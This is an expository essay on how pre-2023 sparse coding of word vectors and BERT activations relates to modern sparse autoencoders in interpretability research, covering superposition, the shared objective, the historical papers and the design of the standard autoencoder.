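# Sparse coding of language representations before 2023 and modern sparse autoencoders: how the methods differ

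## The problem both methods solve

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders are two methods for splitting a vector, an ordered list of numbers, into a few parts that a person may be able to name. Each part is one direction from a dictionary, a large set of directions learned from the data. From about 2012, researchers in natural language processing applied sparse coding to the vectors that represent words, and by 2021 they had applied it to the internal states of BERT, a language model from Google. Since late 2022, interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside neural networks, have applied sparse autoencoders to the internal states of language models. The two groups wrote down nearly the same equations, but how much else they share is open to argument.

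### Vectors that are hard to read

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these lists from co-occurrence statistics (roughly, which words appear near which others in a large body of text), so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A list often has 300 numbers, and the vectors are called "dense" because almost none of the numbers are zero.

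The lists hold information about what words mean. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". But this information is spread across the numbers in each list. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the individual dimensions of most word embeddings (the numbers in each list) have no meaning of their own.

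*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show why the individual coordinates of a word vector need not mean anything. If you multiply every word vector by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read those vectors by the inverse of M, the model behaves exactly as before, but each coordinate is now a different mixture of the old ones. Since the model works equally well with any such set of axes, there is no reason to expect the axes it ends up with to be meaningful. Such a representation is said to have a non-privileged basis.

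A static word vector also stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and the GPT models, adjusts a word's vector to its context. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a starting vector to each token position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The values a network computes along the way are called its activations. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has from hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in the base version of BERT) to tens of thousands in large ones.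 Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, describe the same sum without using the name, and they found BERT's individual dimensions as meaningless as those of word vectors.

In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis either, but in practice some of its coordinates stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Retraining with random rotations between the stream and the layers removed the extremes from the stream, and the model performed as well as before. The paper tentatively attributes the extremes to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. These coordinates therefore seem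 to stand out as a side effect of training, not because they have interpretable meanings.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer has special axes because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. These coordinates are called neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

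One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, and the network can tolerate this only while few features are active at once.

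Superposition can occur in both word vectors and the residual stream, since it requires only that there be more features than dimensions. It also makes the problem much harder. A well-chosen rotation would be enough if the only problem were arbitrary axes, but no rotation can give each feature its own axis when there are more features than axes.

### The shared model

Both methods therefore look for directions that need not line up with the axes and may outnumber them. The model they share is

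x ≈ Dα

Here x is the data vector, a list of n numbers such as a word vector or the activation at one token position. D is the dictionary, a table with n rows and m columns. Each column dᵢ is called an atom and is a direction in the same space as x. The sparse code α is a list of m coefficients, most of them zero, where αᵢ is the amount of atom i in x. So x is approximately α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ. Zhang and colleagues, Yun and colleagues, and Bricken and colleagues all keep the coefficients at zero or above, so atoms are never subtracted. Bricken and colleagues also add the same constant vector to the sum for every input.

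A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms (m) than the data vectors have dimensions (n). Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 atoms for vectors of 300 dimensions. With an overcomplete dictionary, different mixtures of atoms can rebuild the same vector exactly. For example, suppose n = 2 and there are three atoms of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (3, 4) equals 3d₁ + 4d₂, but it also equals 5d₃ and 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃. Infinitely many other mixtures also rebuild x exactly, so choosing among them requires a criterion besides accuracy.

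We can use sparsity to choose among the three codes. The L0 "norm" of a code is the number of its non-zero entries, which is 2, 1 and 3 for these codes. The L1 norm, written ‖α‖₁, is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is 7, 5 and 6. The code 5d₃ is the sparsest by both measures, but the first code comes second under L0 and the third comes second under L1. L0 is closer to what people mean by "sparse", but finding the code with the fewest non-zero entries is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. For a fixed dictionary, using L1 instead makes the problem convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum.

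Put together, accuracy and sparsity make the shared objective. For each data vector, minimise

‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the original vector and the rebuilt one. The positive number λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty, so raising it makes the codes sparser but the reconstruction worse. Dictionary learning minimises the same quantity, averaged over the data, with respect to D as well. It must also limit the length of the atoms, because otherwise stretching the atoms and shrinking the coefficients to match could push the penalty towards zero.

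L1 is an imperfect substitute for L0. For a single atom d of length 1 and a nonnegative coefficient, the best coefficient is d·x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where d·x measures how far x points along d. The penalty sets weak coefficients to zero, as it should, but also needlessly reduces strong ones by λ/2. In the example above, with λ = 1, the best code is 4.5d₃ instead of 5d₃.

Sparse coding began in the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short, oriented edges. From 16 by 16 pixel patches of nature photographs, they learned 192 "basis functions", now called atoms, by minimising the squared error plus λ times a penalty on the coefficients. They solved for each image's coefficients first, then adjusted the atoms over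 many images. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value (the L1 norm), and all three gave similar atoms, which looked like the cells' receptive fields. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, took up the overcomplete case and made the general point that the three-atom example illustrates, which is that when atoms overlap, the sparsity penalty selects only those that a given input needs.

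The language work descends directly from that research, and Olshausen co-authored both the 2019 paper on word vectors and the 2021 paper on BERT. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) also credit Olshausen and Field with the objective when they introduce sparse autoencoders for vision models in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The 1996 paper notes that the penalty amounts to assuming that the coefficients are statistically independent. Mencattini and colleagues object to a similar assumption, that neighbouring patches of an image choose their atoms independently, and blame it for features with holes in them.

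### What a code looks like

As an example, Yun and colleagues write the static vector of the word "apple" as a weighted sum of "mobile&IT" (0.22), "fruit" (0.16), "organism" (0.11), "dessert" (0.09) and a remaining term called "other" (0.42).

The first four names in the sum are labels that people gave to atoms after looking at the words on which each atom has its largest coefficients. Zhang and colleagues' list for "fruit" begins with fruit, fruits, pears, oranges and apples, and their list for "mobile&IT" begins with ipad, iphone, ios, itunes and apple. "Other" combines the remaining atoms in the code, which the 2019 paper left out of its chart for lack of space.

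The number beside each label is that atom's weight, but probably not the raw coefficient α. The five numbers add up to exactly 1, and atoms of length 1 with coefficients that sum to 1 cannot produce a vector longer than 1, whereas the word vectors in the 2019 paper have an average length of about 7.2. The numbers are most naturally read as shares of the total, though neither paper states this. On that reading, 22% of the code for "apple" goes to phones and software, 16% to fruit, 11% to living things and 9% to dessert. The largest share, 42%, has no name in the example. The code is still appealing because it separates the company from the fruit, two senses that the static vector combined in one list of 300 opaque numbers.

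### Solving for the code or predicting it

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its output side, the decoder, is simply the dictionary: it computes Dα. Its input side, the encoder, has a table of weights W with m rows and n columns and a list b of m constants, or biases. Set next to each other, the two ways of getting a code are

sparse coding: solve for the α that minimises ‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

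sparse autoencoder: α = ReLU(Wx + b)

Sparse coding runs a new optimisation to find the code for each input x. An SAE instead learns encoder weights W and a bias b during training, along with the dictionary D. It then computes the code for any input by multiplying by W, adding b and setting negative values to zero. The training objective in *Towards Monosemanticity* is still squared error plus an L1 penalty, as in sparse coding.

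### Why the line falls at 2023

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues published their decomposition of a one-layer transformer, using autoencoders trained on 8 billion activations. They gave superposition as their reason for doing it. The method has since become routine. In a table of earlier work in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), only one of the nine entries up to 2021 uses an autoencoder, while all three from 2023 and 2024 do.

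The 2023 boundary between the two methods is blurry, because sparse autoencoders had already been applied to language representations. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues applied one to GloVe and word2vec vectors. In December 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report that already had the ReLU encoder, the L1 penalty and superposition as its motive. The new practice took hold in 2023, but that year marks a change in who did the work and what they wanted from it more than the invention of a technique.

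One view is that sparse autoencoders continue the older method, using the same mathematical model and objective but less computation to get the code. The other is that they are a different kind of tool, which researchers build at far greater scale to find the parts a language model uses in its computation and test what those parts do.

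## The view that sparse autoencoders continue an older method

On this view, decomposing word vectors in 2012 and decomposing transformer activations in 2023 were the same problem, and a sparse autoencoder is a fast but somewhat inaccurate substitute for the solver, the program that optimises each code.

### Who holds it

Mencattini and colleagues define an SAE as "an amortized approximation to sparse coding". "Amortized" is a term from statistics, meaning here that the computation used to train the encoder once is spread over all the codes it later produces. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents properties of its input as directions that add together. If that is right, and only a few properties are present in any one input, then recovering them is a sparse coding problem, which the SAE's encoder solves approximately.

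Klindt and colleagues apply the same idea to the history, reading work from 1989 to 2024 as one procedure with three steps: assume that the representations are linear, apply some sparse method, and check whether people can interpret the result. On this reading, an SAE is sparse coding with a learned encoder in place of the solver. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) likewise say that the SAE's training objective keeps the form of the sparse coding objective and that the methods differ in how they infer the codes. O'Neill and Klindt wrote both papers with different colleagues, so the papers are more like a single opinion than independent ones.

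It is less clear that Bricken and colleagues hold this view. They say their decomposition of activation vectors "is not new", because it is common in dictionary learning. They also argue that if superposition occurs, it calls for finding sparse codes over an overcomplete dictionary, which is the classic problem of dictionary learning.

The continuity described so far is in the problem being solved. "Towards Monosemanticity" only implies that the method is also the same, by calling the SAE a weak dictionary learning algorithm. It gives two reasons for choosing the SAE. The first is that it scales to very large datasets. The second, which counts against the continuity view, is a concern that an iterative solver might be too strong and recover features that the network itself cannot read. If so, the encoder's weakness is partly an advantage, whereas on the continuity view it is only a drawback.

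*xSense* (2018) equated the two methods before any of these papers appeared. The system, which generates definitions of word senses, included a sparse autoencoder for word vectors. *xSense* treated the decoder's weights as the same kind of thing as the "discourse atoms" that other researchers had found by sparse coding, but gave no argument for this.

### The argument from the parts of an SAE

The best argument for the view is that a researcher can replace a trained SAE's encoder, W and b, with any sparse coding solver without changing the dictionary's atoms. The decoder is itself a dictionary in the sense that Olshausen and Field used in the 1990s, so a solver can compute codes for it. O'Neill and colleagues describe this practice under the name "inference-time optimisation". They also did the reverse in experiments on artificial data, where they fixed a known dictionary and trained an encoder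 for it.

The argument from the parts does not account for how the dictionary and the encoder adapt to each other during training. An atom that a one-step encoder cannot detect reliably is of little use to an SAE, so the dictionary it learns may differ from the one a solver would have found on the same data. Replacing the encoder after training does not undo this effect on the dictionary. How much the effect matters is an empirical question.

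The view also has historical support, because the older language papers already contain most of the components of the modern method.

### Murphy and colleagues: few properties, all of them positive

In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) concluded from evidence about human memory that a plausible model of word meaning should store only positive facts, have many kinds of property available, and use only a few of them for each word. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a thing, their combined answers usually contain ten or twenty properties, with little overlap between different kinds of thing. People also don't seem to store negative facts, such as that dogs do not have wheels.

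Dense vectors fail on all of this. In one dense model they built, the nearest neighbours of "pear" were sensible (mango, plum, cranberry). But the top words on the dimension where "pear" had its largest weight included "action", "records" and "government".

Their input was a table of co-occurrence counts from web text, recording which documents each word appears in and which grammatical relations it has with other words. They converted the counts to positive pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs than chance would predict, with negative values replaced by zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for compressing a table into fewer dense dimensions, then reduced each word to 2,000 numbers. In the notation of the previous section, they minimised, summed over all words,

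‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with α ≥ 0 and no atom longer than 1

They set λ to 0.05 and called the method non-negative sparse embedding, or NNSE. Only the codes must be non-negative, so the atoms may have negative entries. The objective is the shared one from the previous section, and ReLU imposes the same constraint, α ≥ 0, in an SAE.

The code for "pear" has a weight of 0.84 on an atom for fruit (raspberry, peach, pear) and 0.25 on another for fruit in the plural (peaches, apricots, pears), followed by 0.10 for trees and smaller weights for prepared foods. "Motorbike" has 0.69 for cycling and motorcycling and 0.35 for leisure vehicles, followed by car dealers, accident lawsuits and motor racing. In the model with 1,000 atoms, the average word used about 51 of them. The paper's figure of 99.95% zeros for this model must be an error, since 51 out of 1,000 leaves about 95%. At its best, NNSE matched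 SVD at predicting human judgements of word similarity and patterns of brain activity, and people found its dimensions much easier to interpret than SVD's.

Murphy and colleagues' dictionary lacks one feature of SAEs, overcompleteness, because it has only 1,000 atoms for vectors of 2,000 dimensions. They note, however, that their method allows overcomplete dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues insist that overcompleteness is not a trivial addition, because without sparsity it would make the codes impossible to recover.

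### Faruqui and colleagues: overcomplete codes, with or without amounts

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, did use more atoms than dimensions. They also left the counting of words to others and started from finished vectors of four kinds, including GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec. Their objective is

‖X − DA‖² + λΩ(A) + τ‖D‖²

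Here X holds all the word vectors side by side, A holds their codes, and Ω(A) is the L1 norm of the codes. The last term penalises large entries in the dictionary, which serves the same purpose as Murphy and colleagues' limit on the length of the atoms. Faruqui and colleagues chose τ so that the atoms had a length of about 1.

They added two variants to bring word vectors closer to linguistic theory, which sorts words into discrete classes, and to the yes-or-no features that many language-processing programs used at the time. One requires the coefficients to be non-negative. (The printed formula also requires this of the dictionary, but the text requires it only of the coefficients.) The other requires every coefficient to be 0 or 1, so that a word either has a property or lacks it. Solving the binary problem exactly is NP-hard, and 100,000 words with 1,000 atoms would mean about 100 million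 unknowns. They therefore solved the non-negative problem and changed every non-zero coefficient to 1.

More than 90% of the entries in the codes were zero. The codes did better than the dense vectors they came from on average across a set of benchmark tasks, and human judges found their dimensions more coherent. The binary codes did slightly better still, which suggests that the size of a coefficient doesn't carry much information. Berend (2016), in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, also discarded the sizes, keeping only the position and sign of each non-zero coefficient, and got results at or near the state of the art in tagging parts of speech and finding names in many languages.

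For these tasks, which atoms represented a word mattered more than the amount of each. SAE researchers do use the amounts. Bricken and colleagues observe that a feature's strength seems to track intensity or confidence, and they count this as evidence for superposition. The model allows meaning to be read from either the choice of atoms or their amounts, but the early results give no particular support to reading it from the amounts.

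### Arora and colleagues: why the parts should add up

A good reconstruction shows that a word vector can be written as a sum of a few atoms, but not why it has that structure. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) offered an explanation for the case where the parts are the different senses of an ambiguous word.

Take "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. Suppose that someone went through the whole corpus, marked each occurrence with its sense, and trained a separate vector for each sense as if it were a different word. Arora and colleagues claim that the ordinary vector is approximately a weighted sum of these hypothetical ones:

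v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie as garment) + α₂v(tie as drawn match) + …

with non-negative weights. They call this the Linearity Assertion and describe the senses as lying in "linear superposition", six years before Elhage and colleagues used the word "superposition" for what networks do. It is a surprising claim, because the programs that compute word vectors solve a highly nonlinear problem.

The argument begins with a simplified model of how text arises. The model represents the topic, or "discourse", at each point in a text as a random vector c with a Gaussian distribution. Given c, it draws a short window of n words, choosing each word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), where v(w) is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point in the direction of c are therefore much more likely to appear.

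Now suppose that we see some words and want to estimate the topic. If we see only the word w, the expected value of c is a fixed matrix times v(w). If we see the whole window, it is a different fixed matrix times the sum of the vectors in the window. The two estimates have to agree on average: if we take the window-based estimate for every window containing w and average the results, we must get the estimate based on w alone. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

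v(w) ≈ M u(w)

where u(w) is the average vector of the words found around w (with w itself included), and the matrix M is the same for every word. So, up to a single linear transformation, a word's vector is the average of its contexts.

A word's average context is the average of its senses' average contexts, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "tie" means the garment in 30% of its occurrences and a drawn match in the other 70%, its average context is 0.3 times the average garment context plus 0.7 times the average match context. Multiplying by M preserves this weighted sum, so v(tie) is about 0.3 v(tie as garment) + 0.7 v(tie as drawn match).

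Arora and colleagues tested several of these steps. They fitted the matrix M on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real vectors (1 means the same direction), compared with about 0.58 for the context averages alone. To test the sum, they made artificial ambiguous words by replacing both words in a random pair with one invented token and training a vector for it. The cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

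Invented words are an easy case because their two "senses" are usually unrelated. For real ambiguous words, the researchers built sense vectors from the definitions and examples in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. That is far above chance in 300 dimensions, but it leaves a good part of the vector unexplained.

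None of this shows how to find the senses when nobody has labelled them. The vector for "tie" can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues' solution was to make all words share one set of atoms, so that the part of "tie" that stands for clothing must also help to rebuild "shoe" and "jacket". They minimised

‖v(w) − Dα‖², summed over all words, with at most k non-zero coefficients in each code

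with k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms. A hard limit on the number of atoms replaces the L1 penalty, so the coefficients do not shrink. Nothing forced them to be positive, but most of them were. Arora and colleagues suggest that the topics present in a text explain a word's appearances better than the topics absent from it.

The five atoms for "tie" lie near trousers and blouse; season and teams; scoreline and goalless; wires and cables; and operatic and soprano. The second and third both concern sport, and the fifth is a mistake. Errors are common in the last atom or two, presumably because a word with three senses still gets five atoms.

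"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" tested the recovered senses with a "police lineup". Students described each of the 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words with eight related words. The algorithm was given a word and 20 senses and had to pick out the ones that belonged to the word. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, compared with about 18% and 20% for random picking. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English performed similarly.

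The lineup is weaker evidence for the atoms than it looks, because the scoring also used the word's own vector. This compensated for the coarseness of the dictionary, which has far fewer atoms than there are word senses. The theorem concerns sense vectors, and the step from senses to shared atoms rests on the hope that there will be a direction for clothing, one for sports matches, and so on.

This work still gives the continuity view a reason, which it would otherwise lack, to expect additive structure in language representations. That reason does not carry over to transformers unchanged. The weights in the theorem are frequencies over a whole corpus, so the vector for "tie" always contains every sense of the word, whereas a transformer's activations are supposed to contain a feature only when it is relevant to the current text.

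### SPINE: a sparse autoencoder in 2017

If the use of an encoder marked the boundary between the older method and the newer one, the boundary would run through the middle of the older literature. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on GloVe and word2vec vectors of 300 dimensions. Its equations are

α = f(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dα + c

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and c is a constant vector. With f as ReLU, this would be the network that interpretability researchers now use. Subramanian and colleagues used a capped version, which also turns any value above 1 into 1, so that every coefficient lies between 0 and 1.

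The loss has three terms:

reconstruction loss + λ₁ × average sparsity loss + λ₂ × partial sparsity loss

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error. Training added random noise to the input vectors to make the codes more robust. The average sparsity loss penalizes a hidden unit only if its mean activity over all words is above a target of 0.15, and the penalty is the square of the excess.

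Setting a target for each unit's mean value is not enough to make a code sparse, because a unit with a value of 0.15 for every word meets the target but is never zero. The partial sparsity loss is meant to prevent this. It adds α(1 − α) for every coefficient α, which is zero when α is 0 or 1 and largest when α is 0.5. A unit that is always 0.15 therefore adds 0.1275 to the loss per word, whereas a unit that is 1 for 15% of words and 0 for the rest has the same mean but adds nothing. Adding this term made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

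They also tried an L1 penalty and found it worse. To get dimensions as coherent as with their own loss, they had to weight the penalty so heavily that reconstruction suffered. They also noted that the L1 penalty is the same whether one unit is active for every word and another for none, or each is active for half of the words. Bricken and colleagues did use L1, and had to keep resetting hidden units that stopped responding to anything during training. These inactive units seem to reflect the same weakness, though L1 may not be their only cause.

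The modern SAE combines two components published by 2017, the network used by Subramanian and colleagues and the penalty used by both Murphy and colleagues and Faruqui and colleagues.

Subramanian and colleagues did not see their method, SPINE, as continuing sparse coding. Crowdworkers found its dimensions much more coherent than those produced by Faruqui and colleagues' method. Subramanian and colleagues attributed this to the expressiveness of neural networks, which can make nonlinear transformations, while matrix factorisation is linear. This contrast is weak, because both methods reconstruct the vector linearly, and in both the code depends on the vector nonlinearly, since a sparsity penalty sets small coefficients to zero. If anything, Faruqui and colleagues' method has the advantage in finding codes, because it uses a solver, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder like SPINE's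 cannot recover the best code for every sparse input. The two methods also had different losses, so SPINE's better ratings may have come from its loss rather than its encoder.

### Word factors

Zhang and colleagues went back to a solver and used NNSE's objective, except for a factor of ½ on the reconstruction error. They rejected binary codes and a fixed number of atoms per word because words differ in how many parts they have and in how strong each part is. They applied the method to GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, and during training they sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

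They call the atoms "word factors" and could interpret more than 90% of them. A "female" factor, for instance, had positive coefficients on the female words they checked and zero on the male ones. The standard analogy test for word vectors has 14 kinds of question, such as country to nationality or adjective to superlative, and they found factors that captured the relation in each.

They also edited word vectors by adding or subtracting four times a factor, then found the nearest word to the result. "King" plus the female factor gave "queen", "hospital" plus the vehicle factor gave "ambulance", and "kindle" minus the book factor gave "ipad". Unexpected factors reflected the training text or the way the vectors were built. In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, "king" contains a bedding factor, from king-size beds, which is missing when the training text is Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds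 words out of strings of letters, "sing" has far too much of a tense factor because it ends in "-ing".

This closely resembles how researchers later described SAE features. Zhang and colleagues also mention preliminary results on transformers, and Yun and colleagues followed up with work on BERT two years later.

Some work of the period aimed at readable dimensions without using sparse coding. *Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model of the topics in documents, to produce word vectors with one non-negative dimension per fine-grained sense.

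### One object under several names

Differences in vocabulary make it hard to see how similar these models are. The table below gives each team's terms for an atom (a column of D) and for the coefficients that measure how much of it a vector contains.

| Work | Atom | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | dictionary entry | the word's embedding |
| Faruqui and colleagues | basis vector | sparse overcomplete word vector |
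| Arora and colleagues | discourse atom, or atom of discourse | coefficients |
| Subramanian and colleagues | no special name (output weights of a hidden unit) | the word's embedding, or the activations of the hidden units |
| Zhang and colleagues | word factor | activations |
| Bricken and colleagues | feature direction | feature activations |

A discourse atom, a word factor and a feature direction are the same mathematical object. Interpretability researchers usually use "feature" to mean the direction together with its activations, which older papers on word vectors often call a "dimension" of the sparse embedding.

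Some terms and symbols in these papers are easy to confuse. "Embedding" sometimes means the dense input and sometimes the sparse output. A "discourse" is different from a discourse atom, because Arora and colleagues think that the topic at a typical point in a text combines three or four atoms. The letter A stands for the codes in Murphy's and Faruqui's papers and for the atoms in Arora's.

### Different motives, and no working model

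Anyone who holds the continuity view has to account for two differences that the equations do not show.

One difference is motive. Murphy and colleagues wanted a plausible account of how people store meanings, Faruqui and colleagues wanted better inputs for language-processing programs, Arora and colleagues wanted word senses, and Zhang and colleagues wanted a way to visualise word vectors. Bricken and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer a network by splitting it into components and working out how these interact. A solver returns the same atoms whatever its user's motive, but the motive did affect which part of the result people kept. In the work on NNSE and SPINE, and in Faruqui and colleagues' paper, the product is the set of codes, which replace the original word vectors, and the dictionary is mostly a means of getting them. Reverse-engineering a network also requires the atoms, because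 an atom's direction determines what the later parts of the network receive when the feature is active.

The other difference, which is harder to explain away, is that none of the five older papers tests an atom inside a working model. Their evaluations relied on people's judgments of the dimensions or on new classifiers trained on the codes. A new classifier will use whatever information the code contains, so a good score shows that the code has kept the information, but not whether any existing model relied on those atoms. Zhang and colleagues' edits come closest to such a test, but they show only which word vector lies nearest to the edited one. Under Bricken and colleagues' stricter standard, changing a feature's activation should affect the later computation in a way that fits the feature's description, and the features together should account for much of what the layer does.

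Defenders of continuity can find a decent answer in the same paper. The SAE's training objective does not account for a feature's effects on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues can use those effects as an independent check. They apply the check to a finished dictionary, and it would work just as well on a dictionary from a sparse coding solver. The claim that the decomposition is the same therefore survives, but it remains unknown whether discourse atoms or word factors would have passed the check, because the researchers who found them studied the word vectors apart from any model that used them.

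## The view that sparse autoencoders are a new kind of instrument

The second view starts from the fact that the older language papers did not test what an atom does inside a working model. Interpretability researchers treat a good set of codes as a starting point, because they can switch off, turn up or trace each part of a code while the network runs.

### Features as a network's variables

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted to identify and enumerate all of a network's features so that they could be confident a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. One example is enough to show that a model can deceive, but showing that it can't requires a claim about everything inside it, and therefore a list of its parts. They compared identifying features to splitting a computer program's memory into variables. Later steps of a program use its variables, so the comparison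 fits the standard that Bricken and colleagues later set, under which a feature must also affect the later computation.

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to get a list of a network's features. The first is to train networks without superposition. They did this in their toy models by penalising the L1 norm of the hidden activations, which reduced performance somewhat. The second is to take an ordinary network and look for an overcomplete set of directions afterwards, which they called a relatively standard but massive sparse coding problem. The third is a hybrid in which researchers change the network enough to make the later search easier. Searching afterwards doesn't affect the network's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for.

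Bricken and colleagues explored all three and gave up on the first because they found that neurons can respond to unrelated things even without superposition. Their example is a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, reading text with four equally common contexts whose correct next tokens are A, B, C and D respectively. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model predicts A correctly when the neuron is on and must guess among three tokens when it is off. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two contexts. That left them with searching for directions in a finished network, and they tried several classic solvers before settling on a sparse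 autoencoder.

### From artificial data to language models

Conjecture had already tried an autoencoder in December 2022, in direct response to the work on toy models. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Conjecture's researchers first made artificial data from features they chose themselves. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and mixed a few at a time, making some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They trained the autoencoder only on the mixtures. For each true direction, they then found the learned atom with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged these similarities.

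The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong atoms. The result held over a roughly tenfold range of penalties and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true set. The results on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model looked different enough from the artificial case that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

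Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, using 5 to 50 million activation vectors. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU.

Bricken and colleagues instead decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer they had trained on 100 billion tokens. They chose such a small model partly because a feature's effect on the output is nearly linear there, and so easy to calculate. They acknowledge as a drawback that features are also more likely to be linear in such a model than in a deeper one.

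### The standard autoencoder

Later papers usually take Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder as their baseline. With the same symbols as before, it is

α = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dα + c

where every atom in D has length 1. Training minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, as before.

The constant vector c represents a typical activation. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back, so the atoms only need to describe how an activation differs from c. Bricken and colleagues call the subtraction a pre-encoder bias. They start c at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, then adjust it during training. Subtracting c doesn't let the encoder compute anything new, because it is equivalent to changing the encoder's bias: W(x − c) + b = Wx + (b − Wc). But in toy problems whose data had an offset, the autoencoder did not work properly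 without this subtraction.

Row i of W is the detector for feature i. The feature is active when the dot product of the detector and x − c is greater than −bᵢ. Cunningham and colleagues found that their biases were always negative in practice, so an activation needed a large enough positive component along the detector to make the feature active. A negative bias acts as a threshold, but it also lowers the feature's coefficient whenever the feature is active.

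Fixing the length of the atoms, like the limits in the older papers, prevents training from lowering the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking their coefficients. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lets the lengths vary but multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

ReLU can also leave features dead. If a feature's reading is below zero for every input, its coefficient is always zero, and so is the gradient that would adjust its detector, so ordinary training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling dead features. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, they looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one of these inputs for each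 dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss, which favored the inputs that the autoencoder rebuilt worst. The drawn input, scaled to length 1, became the feature's new atom. It also became the new detector, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live features' detectors so that the feature would fire only weakly at first.

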